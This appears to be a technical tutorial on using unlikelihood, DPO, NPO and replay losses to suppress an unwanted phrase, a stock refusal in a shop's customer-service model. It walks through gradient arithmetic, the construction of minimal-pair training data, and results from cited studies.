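# Unlikelihood and Pairwise Preference Losses for Suppressing Unwanted Phrasing in Fine-Tuned Language Models

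## What the three losses do and the terms needed to follow them

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on examples of the task its developers want it to do. The resulting model often repeats wording they don't want, such as a cliché, a banned expression or a stock refusal. Developers can reduce such wording by changing the loss, which is the number that training reduces. An unlikelihood loss penalises the model for giving the unwanted phrase a high probability. A pairwise preference loss falls when the model ranks another response above the one that contains the phrase. Either loss can damage behaviour that was fine before, so developers also mix in supervised replay, which is ordinary training on examples of what the model should keep doing.

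A customer asks an online shop's customer-service model how to change a delivery address, and the reply begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Sometimes the model then explains how to change the address anyway, and sometimes the reply ends there. That sentence is the unwanted phrase. Suppression is the fall in how often it appears, relative to the model before training. Retained behaviour is everything the model should still do as before, including some uses of the same sentence, such as when someone asks for another customer's home address.

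### From scores to a loss

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only four tokens to choose from at the start of its reply, including "I'm". The numbers here are invented.

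| First token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Push on the logit if the training answer begins with "You" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | 3 | 0.644 | −0.44 | −0.644 |
| You | 2 | 0.237 | −1.44 | +0.763 |
| To | 1 | 0.087 | −2.44 | −0.087 |
| Sure | 0 | 0.032 | −3.44 | −0.032 |

Nearly two in three replies begin the way the refusal does. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is useful because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

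Supervised fine-tuning pairs a prompt with a good answer and minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of each token in that answer. If the answer is "You can change the address in your account settings", the loss at the first position is 1.44. A gradient step then changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the resulting push on each logit. For the token in the training answer, the push is one minus its probability, and for every other token it is minus that token's probability. The last column of the table lists these values.

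### Why clean answers may not be enough

The step pushes "I'm" down hard because "I'm" holds most of the probability, but it also pushes down "To" and "Sure" by the same rule, and either would have been a good way to begin. The loss at this position depends only on the probability of "You". Say training raises that to 0.5. The other half could all be on "I'm", or it could be spread over "To" and "Sure". The loss is 0.69 either way, but the customer gets the refusal half the time in the first case and never in the second. Welleck and colleagues make the same point about whole models: two of them can have equal perplexity (a standard score that rises with average cross-entropy) and generate very different text.

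A gradient step changes weights that all replies share, so making a good reply more likely can also make a similar bad one more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired dialogue replies. Both the preferred and rejected replies became more likely, and the rejected ones sometimes ended up more likely than the preferred ones. They attribute this to the lack of any penalty in cross-entropy. The result applies only partly to the shop's model, which already writes dialogue. OPT-350M was still learning to do so, which makes good and bad replies alike more likely.

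Leaving unwanted tokens out of the loss can sometimes suppress most of them without a penalty. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on invented author biographies and tried to keep it from writing the authors' names. Before fine-tuning, the model put a name in 57.5% of its replies, mostly by copying it from the question. Ordinary training on the full text reduced this to 34.3%. Leaving the name tokens out of the loss reduced it to 4.1%, and applying an unlikelihood penalty to those tokens reduced it to 1.5%.

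The most recent side-by-side test points to a different weakness. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, trained Gemma 3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model, to stop repeating its usual answer when a question contains a negation. Asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, it should drop "Madrid" and name some other city. They compared supervised fine-tuning, unlikelihood and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a pairwise loss on whole responses. On held-out questions from the source they trained on, the untouched model changed its answer 58% of the time, and every trained version did so more than 96% of the time. What differed was the replacement:

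| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Answer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Supervised | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

Diversity here is one minus the share of the most common answer in each category, so after supervised fine-tuning a single answer made up about 92% of the replies in a typical category. The model had swapped one stock answer for another. Where the old answer was also the substitute it used most, supervised training made the model change its answer less often, with the rate falling from 34.2% to 18.8%. Unlikelihood and DPO kept the answers varied, but about half of the new ones were the wrong kind of answer. Negated trivia questions differ considerably from customer service, and the percentages won't transfer, but it is easy to imagine both failures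 in the shop. A model could open every reply with the same cheerful new sentence, or it could avoid the apology and say something useless.

### The combined objective

Each loss leaves a gap that another might fill, which is the reason for adding them up. In words, the objective is to keep doing what was good, make the phrase less likely, and prefer something better in its place:

L = L_replay + a · L_unlikelihood + b · L_pair

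L_replay is cross-entropy on examples of retained behaviour. L_unlikelihood sums −log(1 − p) over the negative candidates, the tokens that should become less likely at a given position. For example, "I'm" adds 1.03 to this loss at its present probability of 0.644, but only 0.05 once that probability falls to 0.05. L_pair decreases as the model learns to rank a chosen response or token above a rejected one. The weights a and b set the strength of each penalty relative to L_replay, and setting one to zero removes its term.

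The three-term sum generalises shorter sums that researchers have tried. In early experiments for *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) found that lowering the likelihood of bad replies worked only when combined with ordinary training to preserve the model's original performance. In their tests on malicious replies, they weighted the ordinary training term at 0.1 on one dataset and 1 on two others. Hong and colleagues added a pair term to supervised fine-tuning, with a weight between 0.1 and 0.25 depending on the model. A newer objective, *SLIME* (2026), includes a term to keep up the likelihood of the chosen response and a safeguard against pushing the rejected response's token probabilities too low. These studies don't establish whether all three terms are useful for suppressing a given phrase.

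The sum as written also puts no explicit limit on how far the model may drift. Developers measure drift by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before suppression training, called the reference model, and comparing the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position, this is the sum over all tokens of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If training moves the four opening tokens from the probabilities in the first table to 0.05, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, the KL divergence at that position is about 0.81. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. Training is meant to produce a large value on the delivery question, but the value should stay close to zero on a question about opening hours that the model always answered properly.

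*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while human raters judged only its style. DPO needs no separate penalty because its loss includes the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

### Wording, decisions and knowledge

Developers who want to get rid of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" may have different goals. They may want to change the wording, so that the model gives the delivery instructions without the apology, or declines in other words when it must. They may want to change the decision behind the wording, so that the model stops making false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. Or they may want to remove knowledge, so that the model can't supply some fact however anyone asks for it. People often confuse these goals, and the loss formula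 can be the same for all three.

Training against refusals can change how a model words them or whether it refuses at all. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) aimed to stop a model from refusing on one chosen topic. It collected the model's refusals to prompts on that topic and made them less likely using Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a loss that keeps only the rejected half of DPO. A developer who merely disliked the apology might well collect the same strings. The two projects differ in their choice of prompts and in what training offers in place of the refusal. Using a reworded refusal as the chosen response should leave the decision unchanged, while using the delivery instructions would train the model to comply. A one-sided loss makes text less likely without specifying a replacement, so either the wording or the decision could change.

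A model can largely stop using certain words and still keep most of what it learned from text containing them. In the biography experiment of Wang and colleagues, the model that wrote names in only 1.5% of its replies, using "he" and "she" instead, still answered 22.3% of questions about those people fully correctly, as judged by another language model. That is about six points lower than the 28.2% reached by ordinary training on the same text, but well above the untrained model's 3.5%. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to change how a model talks, but it suggests that suppressing a phrase will not delete the facts behind it.

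### Banning tokens instead

Software can block a phrase without training by forbidding tokens while the model is writing, but a simple ban acts on the phrase's first token, which also begins other words and sentences. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic", so that banning it also bans every other word whose first token is "cat". Banning "I'm" in the shop's model would likewise block "I'm checking your order now". In their tests on a Gemma model, a ban list of 8,000 patterns lowered writing quality from 67.8 to 28 out of 100, though they regard a list that long as a stress test, and banning one sentence would do far less harm. Their own sampler instead waits until the entire phrase has appeared, then goes back to where it began, lowers that token's probability and draws again. It suppressed every listed pattern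 without loss of quality, but it slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Neither method changes the model's own probabilities, so the phrase returns as soon as someone runs the model without the filter.

### How the methods developed

Work on these losses began with chatbots that gave dull replies. In the dialogue models that He and Glass studied in 2019, a single reply such as "I don't know" could make up around 30% of all output. Their negative training lowered the log-likelihood of replies that appeared above a set frequency. Later that year, Welleck and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss to reduce repetition. When their baseline model chose the most probable token at each step, 44% of the four-word sequences in a typical continuation were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Training with the new loss reduced this to 6% but raised perplexity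 slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. In *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) objected that negative training missed generic replies that happened to be rare and allowed rare but meaningless ones.

Preference losses became dominant from 2023. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) compared its new loss with several baselines, including one called "Unlikelihood", which raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. NPO and the odds-ratio loss of Hong and colleagues followed in 2024. In 2025, researchers turned to losses that act on individual tokens. Wang and colleagues chose the loss for each token according to risk, and Paech and colleagues introduced Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which applies a pairwise loss only to the token that would begin the unwanted phrase. Unlikelihood is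 still used as a baseline and still criticized, most recently in *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which argues that the penalty grows without limit on tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as commas and spaces.

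## Specifying the unwanted phrase and building the training examples

Developers start by defining the unwanted phrase and collecting examples of it, because a loss can only act on text that someone has marked. If they mark the wrong tokens, even a well-designed loss will suppress the wrong words.

### Measuring the phrase

Counting how often the model writes the phrase is easy, but the count means little without something to compare it with. Paech and colleagues compare it with human writing. Their over-use ratio for a pattern p is

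ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

where f_model and f_human are the pattern's frequencies in text by the model and text by people. They collected 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model, using prompts from Reddit, and took the human frequencies from a word-frequency library, Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. Gemma-3-12b wrote the name "Elara" at 85,513 times the human rate. It wrote "heart hammered ribs" at 1,192 times the human rate. (They removed words like "against" and "his" before counting sequences, so the phrase looks clipped.)

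Ratios this large depend heavily on how often the phrase appears in human writing. Human writers rarely name a character Elara, so a few more uses in the human text would lower the ratio a great deal. A phrase that never appears in the human text has no ratio, so Paech and colleagues give such phrases a separate quota, 480 of the 2,000 places on one of their ban lists. They also blocked "It's not X, it's Y", although it was only 6.3 times as common in some models as in human writing. It helps to record the raw count alongside the ratio, and also the number of prompts that produced the phrase, because one long story can repeat a character's name fifty times. Paech and colleagues count a pattern only if it appears in responses to at least three prompts.

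They also warn that the over-used phrases of creative writing differ from those of professional writing, so the online shop needs its own baseline. Past replies from its human staff would do. Suppose the model writes "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 1,800 of 20,000 replies and the staff wrote it in 24 of 20,000. The rates are 9% and 0.12%, and the ratio is 75. (These numbers are invented.)

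A ratio of 75 doesn't tell the shop which of the 1,800 refusals were wrong. For that, someone has to sort them by what the customer asked. Li and colleagues used a score that can help with the sorting, called source entropy, which measures how widely a reply r is spread over different questions q:

H(r) = −Σ p(q | r) · log p(q | r)

A reply scores zero if it always follows the same question and log n if it follows n questions equally often. In a dataset of everyday conversations, five versions of "I don't know" scored between 6.8 and 12.1, while the median reply scored 0.92. A refusal that follows questions about delivery, returns and gift cards would also score high. But a stock refusal with a few unusual words added at the end is a new string that follows only one question, so it scores zero. Scoring only the first sentence of each reply would catch it. "You're welcome" would score high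 too but shouldn't be suppressed, so a person still needs to pick out the unwanted phrases from the high-scoring replies.

### Strings, patterns and classifiers

The simplest detector looks for an exact string. Paech and colleagues ignore capitalization and require that no letter come directly before or after the string, so "cat" doesn't match "cation". Exact matching is easy to check and gives few false positives, but a search for "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" misses "I am sorry, but I cannot help with that", which most readers would consider the same sentence.

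A regular expression, which is a formula for a family of strings, can cover such variants. One for the shop might be:

`I(['’]m| am) (so |very )?sorry,? but I (can['’]t|cannot|am unable to)`

This pattern matches both the straight and the curly apostrophe, which look alike but are different characters. It still misses "Unfortunately, I'm unable to assist", and it also matches "I'm sorry, but I can't find that order. Could you check the number?", which is a good reply. Looser patterns produce more false matches. One pattern that Paech and colleagues use for "It's not X, it's Y" has a list of more than thirty words that cancel the match, including "right", "still" and "goal", each presumably added to fix a false match.

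A classifier can recognise wordings that nobody listed. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether a chatbot had mentioned a forbidden topic, directly or indirectly. On 200 replies, GPT-4 agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 95.5% of the time. That is good enough when about a third of replies contain the topic, as they did for the untrained models in that test, but much less good for a rare phrase. If 1% of replies contain the phrase and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the others, 1,000 replies will produce about 20 false alarms and at most 10 correct flags.

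A judge of this kind also labels the reply as a whole, whereas an unlikelihood loss requires labels for the specific tokens whose probability it should lower. One reasonable approach is to mark those tokens in the training data with strings or regular expressions and use the classifier to find the paraphrases they miss.

### From the phrase to its tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually treats a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one, and a capital letter changes the token again. "Sorry" at the start of a reply, " sorry" in the middle of a sentence and "sorry" after a bracket can be three separate vocabulary entries. Penalising only the entry for "sorry" may leave a more common form unpenalised.

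The safer way is to tokenize each whole reply, find the phrase in its text, and work out which tokens cover the phrase's characters. Paech and colleagues do this for their regular expressions, mapping the first character of a match to the token that contains it.

The earlier arithmetic treated "I'm" as a single token to keep things short. Many tokenizers split it. A plausible split of the stock refusal and of an expression of sympathy looks like this, with an underscore for a leading space:

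| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I | 'm | _sorry | , | _but | _I | _can | 't |
| Sympathy | I | 'm | _sorry | _to | _hear | _that | | |

The two share their first three tokens and first differ at position 4, so making the comma a negative candidate after "I'm sorry" would not directly penalise "I'm sorry to hear that". But it would penalise the comma in "I'm sorry, that sounds frustrating", and making "but" a negative candidate after the comma would penalise "I'm sorry, but your parcel is running late". Even the full eight-token sequence doesn't identify the stock refusal, because the useful reply about the missing order number also contains it. These replies first differ at the ninth token, where the useful reply has "find" and the refusal has "help".

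A later penalty affects less of the text that developers want to keep. But a model that has already written "I'm sorry, but I can't" has few ways to continue, and if "help" becomes unlikely it will probably write "assist". An early penalty leaves room for a different sentence altogether, but puts more wanted text at risk. Developers can reduce that risk by choosing the position separately for each prompt, because the model's probabilities depend on the prompt as well as on the words so far. The penalty can fall on the first token in a reply to the delivery question, which needs no apology, but not in a reply about a broken parcel, where an apology is appropriate. Training on delivery replies will still make apologies somewhat less likely in replies about broken parcels, so the training data needs examples of those too.

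### Rewriting only the offending part

A pairwise loss also needs a chosen response for each rejected one. The usual recipe is to sample replies from the model, keep those with the phrase, and rewrite only the part that offends. The two responses then form a minimal pair:

| | Reply to "How do I change my delivery address?" |
|---|---|
| Rejected | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Open Account, then Addresses, and choose Edit. |
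| Chosen | You can change it in your account settings. Open Account, then Addresses, and choose Edit. |

The chosen and rejected replies in each pair follow the same instructions and are roughly the same length. If every chosen reply were shorter, the model could lower its loss by writing less. The new openings should also vary so that none of them becomes the next stock phrase.

Some rejected replies end at the refusal, so a small edit can't fix them and someone has to write the missing instructions. The two replies in such a pair differ in whether they refuse as well as in wording, so these pairs should have their own label in the data.

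Two projects from 2024 established the method for building these examples. In one, Castricato and colleagues wanted a chatbot to avoid a topic when its instructions ruled it out. They used Direct Principle Feedback, in which a model criticises and rewrites a response that breaks the rule, and DPO trains on the original as the rejected response and the rewrite as the chosen one. Earlier pipelines had sampled several responses and ranked them. GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas, with one to avoid and the other to discuss instead. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, then wrote conversations that led up to a forbidden mention and rewrote the last turn. The model wrote each conversation from a plan, but the researchers had to hide the plan during rewriting because the mention otherwise tended to remain.

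The finished dataset had 162,000 conversations. Its filters are worth copying. They removed any conversation in which the forbidden topic appeared before the last turn, was missing from the rejected version of that turn, or remained in the chosen version. Close matches counted as well as exact ones.

Before training, OpenHermes-13B mentioned the topic in 34% of its test replies, and an instruction to avoid it made no difference. After one pass through the data, it mentioned the topic in 15% of replies when instructed not to, close to GPT-4's 13%. Without the instruction, the rate stayed at 34%. General ability barely changed, with the average over four standard tests rising from 61.36 to 61.75 and a conversation score falling from 6.28 to 6.09. The shop's case differs because the shop wants the phrase gone without having to ask each time, and because its rejected replies would come from the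 model in training rather than from another model.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled replies from the model they were training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then told GPT-4-turbo to improve each reply slightly and leave the rest of the text unchanged, a method they call CLAIR. They started with 32,000 prompts and had 29,000 pairs left after dropping revisions that were badly formatted or changed the length too much. For comparison, they built three other datasets from the same prompts. In the first, a judge picked the better of two replies from the model itself. In the second, the judge picked between two replies from other models. In the third, called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen reply from scratch.

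The table gives the fraction of tokens shared by the two replies in a pair, the average number of differing characters, and the best score change across 18 checkpoints on a benchmark of hard questions. APO-zero is a preference loss that also pushes up the absolute likelihood of the chosen reply.

| Dataset | Shared tokens | Characters changed | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
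| CLAIR | 43.1% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Judge, own replies | 39.1% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Judge, other models' replies | 18.1% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.4% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

CLAIR and Stronger Preferred both take their chosen replies from GPT-4-turbo, so the gap in their results is decent evidence that revising a reply works better than writing a new one. However, CLAIR's main reported gain of 7.65 points depends on the choice of loss. With DPO, the revised pairs did worse than ordinary judged pairs. On a later version of the benchmark, though, DPO gained 5.05 points from CLAIR, and the choice of loss made little difference.

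These revisions were also not very minimal. They changed more than a thousand characters on average, while the shop's stock refusal has only about forty. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo corrects a miscount of restaurants in Paris and then adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A reviser can evidently introduce new clichés, so it makes sense to profile the chosen replies for overused phrases as well before training on them.

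### Smaller edits in newer work

More recent work has made the edits narrower. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to highlight what they disliked in long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model then rewrote one highlighted passage at a time, from left to right, and an edit-distance check discarded any step that changed more than one place. This turned 277 answers into 1,303 pairs that each differed by a single edit. In human evaluation, the model trained on these pairs scored 1634 Elo. A model trained on each original paired with its full rewrite scored 1612, and one trained on ordinary comparisons of two answers scored 1465. The difference between single edits and full rewrites was not statistically significant, so the study gives stronger evidence for training on revisions than for splitting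 them into single edits. Annotators needed only 9% more time than for a plain comparison. They almost never marked exactly the same passages, which suggests using a program to set the exact boundaries of a phrase.

People's marks can also be too narrow because changing only the highlighted words may leave a sentence that no longer makes sense. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore let the rewriter adjust the surrounding clause.

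Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, shortened the correction to fewer than two tokens on average. They were teaching Qwen3-32B to obey instructions about how it reasons, for example to think in Chinese and answer in English. An editor finds the first place where the text breaks the instruction and replaces the first wrong token. If the model would then return to its old wording, the editor adds more tokens, one at a time, until the model continues differently. The same test is useful for unwanted phrases, where an edit is long enough once the model no longer returns to the refusal.

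They trained with cross-entropy on only the corrected tokens and left preference losses on such edits for later work. Compliance rose from 13% to 87%. It reached only 40% when they trained on every token of the same texts, which is strong evidence that the choice of tokens to train on matters. Accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, which the training did not target, fell from 61% to 57%.

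Removing near-duplicates, a common data-cleaning step, can delete minimal pairs. The pipeline in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), for instance, filters out texts whose overlap exceeds 0.95 on ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. If developers replace the shop's eight-word refusal in a 200-word reply with eight new words, the overlap between the two versions is 192/200, or 0.96, so a filter that compared them would remove the pair.

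Even a well-made pair affects more than the edited words. Tokens before the edit have the same context in both replies, so their probabilities cancel when the loss compares the two, but tokens after the edit follow different text and don't cancel. *TD-DPO* (2026) builds pairs for conversations about autism that differ in a few key tokens, and it weights the shared tokens differently from the changed ones to account for this. CH-Wang and colleagues report that plain DPO can fail badly on pairs with a single edit.

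### Whose mistakes to train on

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines preference data as on-policy when it comes from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Developers can also make a rejected reply by damaging a good one. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) alters one detail of a correct answer, such as by shifting a number by 10 to 20% or swapping a unit. To target a phrase in the same way, developers would paste the stock refusal into good replies. This would produce tidy pairs with almost no effort, but many of them would show the phrase where the model would never write it, and lowering the probability of something already improbable achieves little.

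Most of the evidence favours building training examples from the model's own mistakes. *CroCo* (2026) trained a multilingual model, EuroLLM-9B, on preference pairs built from its own replies, then repeated the procedure with pairs from another model, aya-3B. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own pairs, while the aya-3B pairs gained 1.7 points at best and often nothing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared probabilities on 2,000 prompts and found that models generally assign higher probability to their own replies than to those in an existing dataset, which gives a penalty more probability to reduce.

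*P²-DPO* (2026) goes further, claiming that DPO can't learn a chosen reply that the reference model would never produce. That may be true in the extreme case, but the CLAIR revisions had low probability under the model they trained and still gave the largest gain in that study. None of these experiments on data sources tested phrase removal, so the case for on-policy negatives rests partly on analogy. Castricato and colleagues used rejected conversations from another model, and these worked well enough.

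The model's mistakes also change as it learns. Yakovleva and colleagues collected new errors throughout training, which raised compliance from 87% to 97%. On kinds of instruction absent from training, however, compliance was only 34%, against 68% with the fixed dataset. Collecting one fresh sample after the first round of training seems a sensible compromise for the shop, mainly to see which new phrase has replaced the old one.

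### The four sets

The examples belong in four sets:

- The phrase to avoid. These are the rejected replies with their rewrites, and they supply the unlikelihood and pairwise losses.
- The phrase in legitimate use. If the shop wants to keep the stock sentence when someone asks for another customer's address, the data has to contain such cases unchanged. For creative writing, Paech and colleagues test this by asking for a short story that uses a banned phrase exactly three times.
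- Similar prompts with the right behaviour. "I'm sorry to hear that" goes here, as do delivery questions that the model already answers properly.
- Held-out paraphrases. These are rewordings of the refusal that training never touches, and they show whether the model has merely learned to refuse in other words. Developers may add paraphrases to the training data as well, but then the test needs different ones.

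The sheet below uses invented counts for illustration and starts with the shop's 1,800 replies containing the phrase. Readers judged that 1,260 were refusals of questions the model should have answered, 450 were correct refusals, and 90 were unclear. Of the 1,260, 900 still gave the instructions and needed only a new opening, while 360 stopped at the refusal and needed a full answer. After the checks on meaning, length and leftover phrases, 1,100 pairs remained.

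| Set | Source | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase to avoid | 820 edited openings and 280 newly written answers | 900 | 200 |
| Phrase in legitimate use | 450 correct refusals, unchanged | 350 | 100 |
| Similar prompts, right behaviour | 2,400 good replies without the phrase | 2,000 | 400 |
| Held-out paraphrases | 300 answerable questions that the model refused in other words | 0 | 300 |

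A random split would put nearly identical delivery questions in both the training and test sets, so the test would partly measure memorization. Castricato and colleagues avoided this by keeping each pair of rivals entirely in training, validation or testing. The shop could split by topic in the same way, for example by reserving all gift card questions for the test. The 90 unclear replies stay out of every set until someone decides how the model should handle them.

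## Penalising the phrase directly with unlikelihood and other one-sided losses

The simplest way to use the marked examples is with a one-sided loss, which lowers the probability of the phrase without specifying a replacement. Researchers mostly use gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO. These losses differ mainly in how strongly they keep lowering the phrase's probability once it has become rare.

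### Good answers and the model's own replies

Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood in a token-level and a sequence-level form. The token-level form adds a penalty to ordinary training on a good answer. At position t the loss is

L(t) = −log p(x_t) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c))

where x_t is the token in the good answer, c runs over the negative candidates at that position, and α is the weight of the penalty. All the probabilities depend on the tokens before position t. The shop's good answer to the delivery question begins "You can change it in your account settings", and "I'm" is the only negative candidate at the first position. A single training step then raises "You" and lowers "I'm".

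This form trains only on existing answers. In use, a model continues from its own words, and it may produce the phrase after text that none of those answers contains, such as an apology after a helpful first sentence. The sequence-level form trains on replies the model writes itself. A detector marks the phrase in each reply, and the loss adds −log(1 − p) for each marked token and nothing for the rest. Welleck and colleagues used this loss for about half of the updates and ordinary training for the others.

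Generating replies during training is slow, so the shop could instead apply the same loss to the replies it has already collected, although these will resemble the model's current writing less and less as training goes on.

### How the penalty moves each logit

Let q be the probability of the negative candidate. When a token's logit rises slightly, softmax raises that token's probability p at the rate p(1 − p). It lowers every other token's probability at a rate equal to the product of the two probabilities. Training moves each logit in the direction that increases log(1 − q), so the chain rule gives the push:

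- on the negative candidate: −q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = −q
- on any other token with probability p: +pq/(1 − q)

Multiplying these by α and adding the push from ordinary training gives the full gradient, which matches the one that Welleck and colleagues derive.

| Token | Push from ordinary training | Push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Next token in the good answer | 1 − p | +αpq/(1 − q) |
| Negative candidate | −q | −αq |
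| Any other token | −p | +αpq/(1 − q) |

Here are two worked cases with α = 1, one where the phrase is the model's most likely opening and one where it is already fairly rare.

| Case | Token | Probability | Ordinary training | Penalty | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely phrase | Good answer | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| | Phrase | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| | All others | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
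| Rare phrase | Good answer | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.08 | +0.38 |
| | Phrase | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.20 |
| | All others | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.18 |

When the phrase is likely enough, training with the penalty raises the probability of unrelated tokens. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the phrase loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have. Ordinary training pushes an unrelated token with probability p down by p, while the penalty pushes it up by αq/(1 − q) times as much, where q is the phrase's probability and α is the penalty's weight. The upward push is larger when q exceeds 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for a weight of 1 and about 0.09 for a weight of 10.

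In the shop's model, where "I'm" had a probability of 0.644, a penalty with a weight of 1 changes the push on "To" from −0.087 to +0.070 and the push on "Sure" from −0.032 to +0.026. This helps, because both are good ways to begin. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the penalty gives the largest lift to the alternative that is already most likely. In a model that refuses a lot, that could easily be "Unfortunately".

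Adding "Unfortunately" to the list of negative candidates may not be enough. Suppose "I'm" is also on the list, with a probability of 0.6, and "Unfortunately" has a probability of 0.1. The penalty on "I'm" pushes the logit of "Unfortunately" up by 0.15, while the penalty on "Unfortunately" pushes it down by 0.10. Ordinary training pushes it down by another 0.10, so the logit falls at a penalty weight of 1 but rises at any weight above 2. Penalising the combined probability of the listed tokens, with −log(1 − sum), avoids this because it pushes each token's logit down by that token's own probability. This follows from the algebra, but I would want an experiment before relying on it.

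### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent maximises the ordinary training loss on the unwanted text, which is the same as minimising log q. Its push on the phrase's logit is −(1 − q). Unlikelihood and NPO can both be written as gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. The last three columns give the size of the downward push for a one-token phrase. For NPO, β is a setting explained below, and 0.6 is the phrase's probability under the reference model.

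| Loss | Weight | q = 0.6 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Unlikelihood | q/(1 − q) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| NPO (β = 1, reference 0.6) | 2q/(q + 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.003 |

Gradient ascent pushes harder against a phrase as its probability q falls. At one occurrence in a thousand, the phrase is almost gone, but the push is near its maximum and stays there because log q has no lower bound. Each further step changes the model's weights by about as much as the last, and the model uses those same weights to write everything else. The unlikelihood update instead shrinks as the phrase gets rarer, because its loss, −log(1 − q), approaches its minimum of zero.

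*Negative Self-Distillation* criticises the loss for growing without limit, which happens as q approaches 1. But the gradient on the phrase's logit never exceeds α, so the danger is smaller than the loss value suggests.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, set out to fix the collapse of gradient ascent. They took the DPO loss and dropped the chosen response, which leaves

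L = (2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

where π is the probability of the whole rejected text under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β controls how quickly the loss lets go. The weight on gradient ascent is 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β). It starts at 1, when the two models are identical, and falls towards zero as the text becomes less likely than it used to be.

NPO's push on a phrase therefore depends on how its current probability compares with its starting probability, while unlikelihood's depends only on the current probability. If the model would write a phrase 1% of the time before training, NPO's first push on it is 0.99 and unlikelihood's is 0.01. NPO pushes hard even on text the model would hardly ever have written, so the choice of rejected replies matters more for NPO.

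The right β also depends on the length of the text. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, halving the probability of a single token lowers NPO's weight only from 1 to 0.97, while halving the probability of each token in a 50-token reply lowers it to 0.06. Applying NPO to one opening token at this setting is therefore close to gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO and gradient ascent coincide as β approaches zero.

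They also prove that, for a simple classifier with nearly unrelated examples, the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but logarithmically under NPO. Unlikelihood also shifts a single logit logarithmically, because its gradient shrinks as q does.

Their main experiment used TOFU, which has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. They started with Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on all the authors and tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, using ten passes through the data and five random seeds. The goal was to match a model that had never trained on those authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two models, and a value above 0.05 means the test finds no clear difference. Utility combines nine scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

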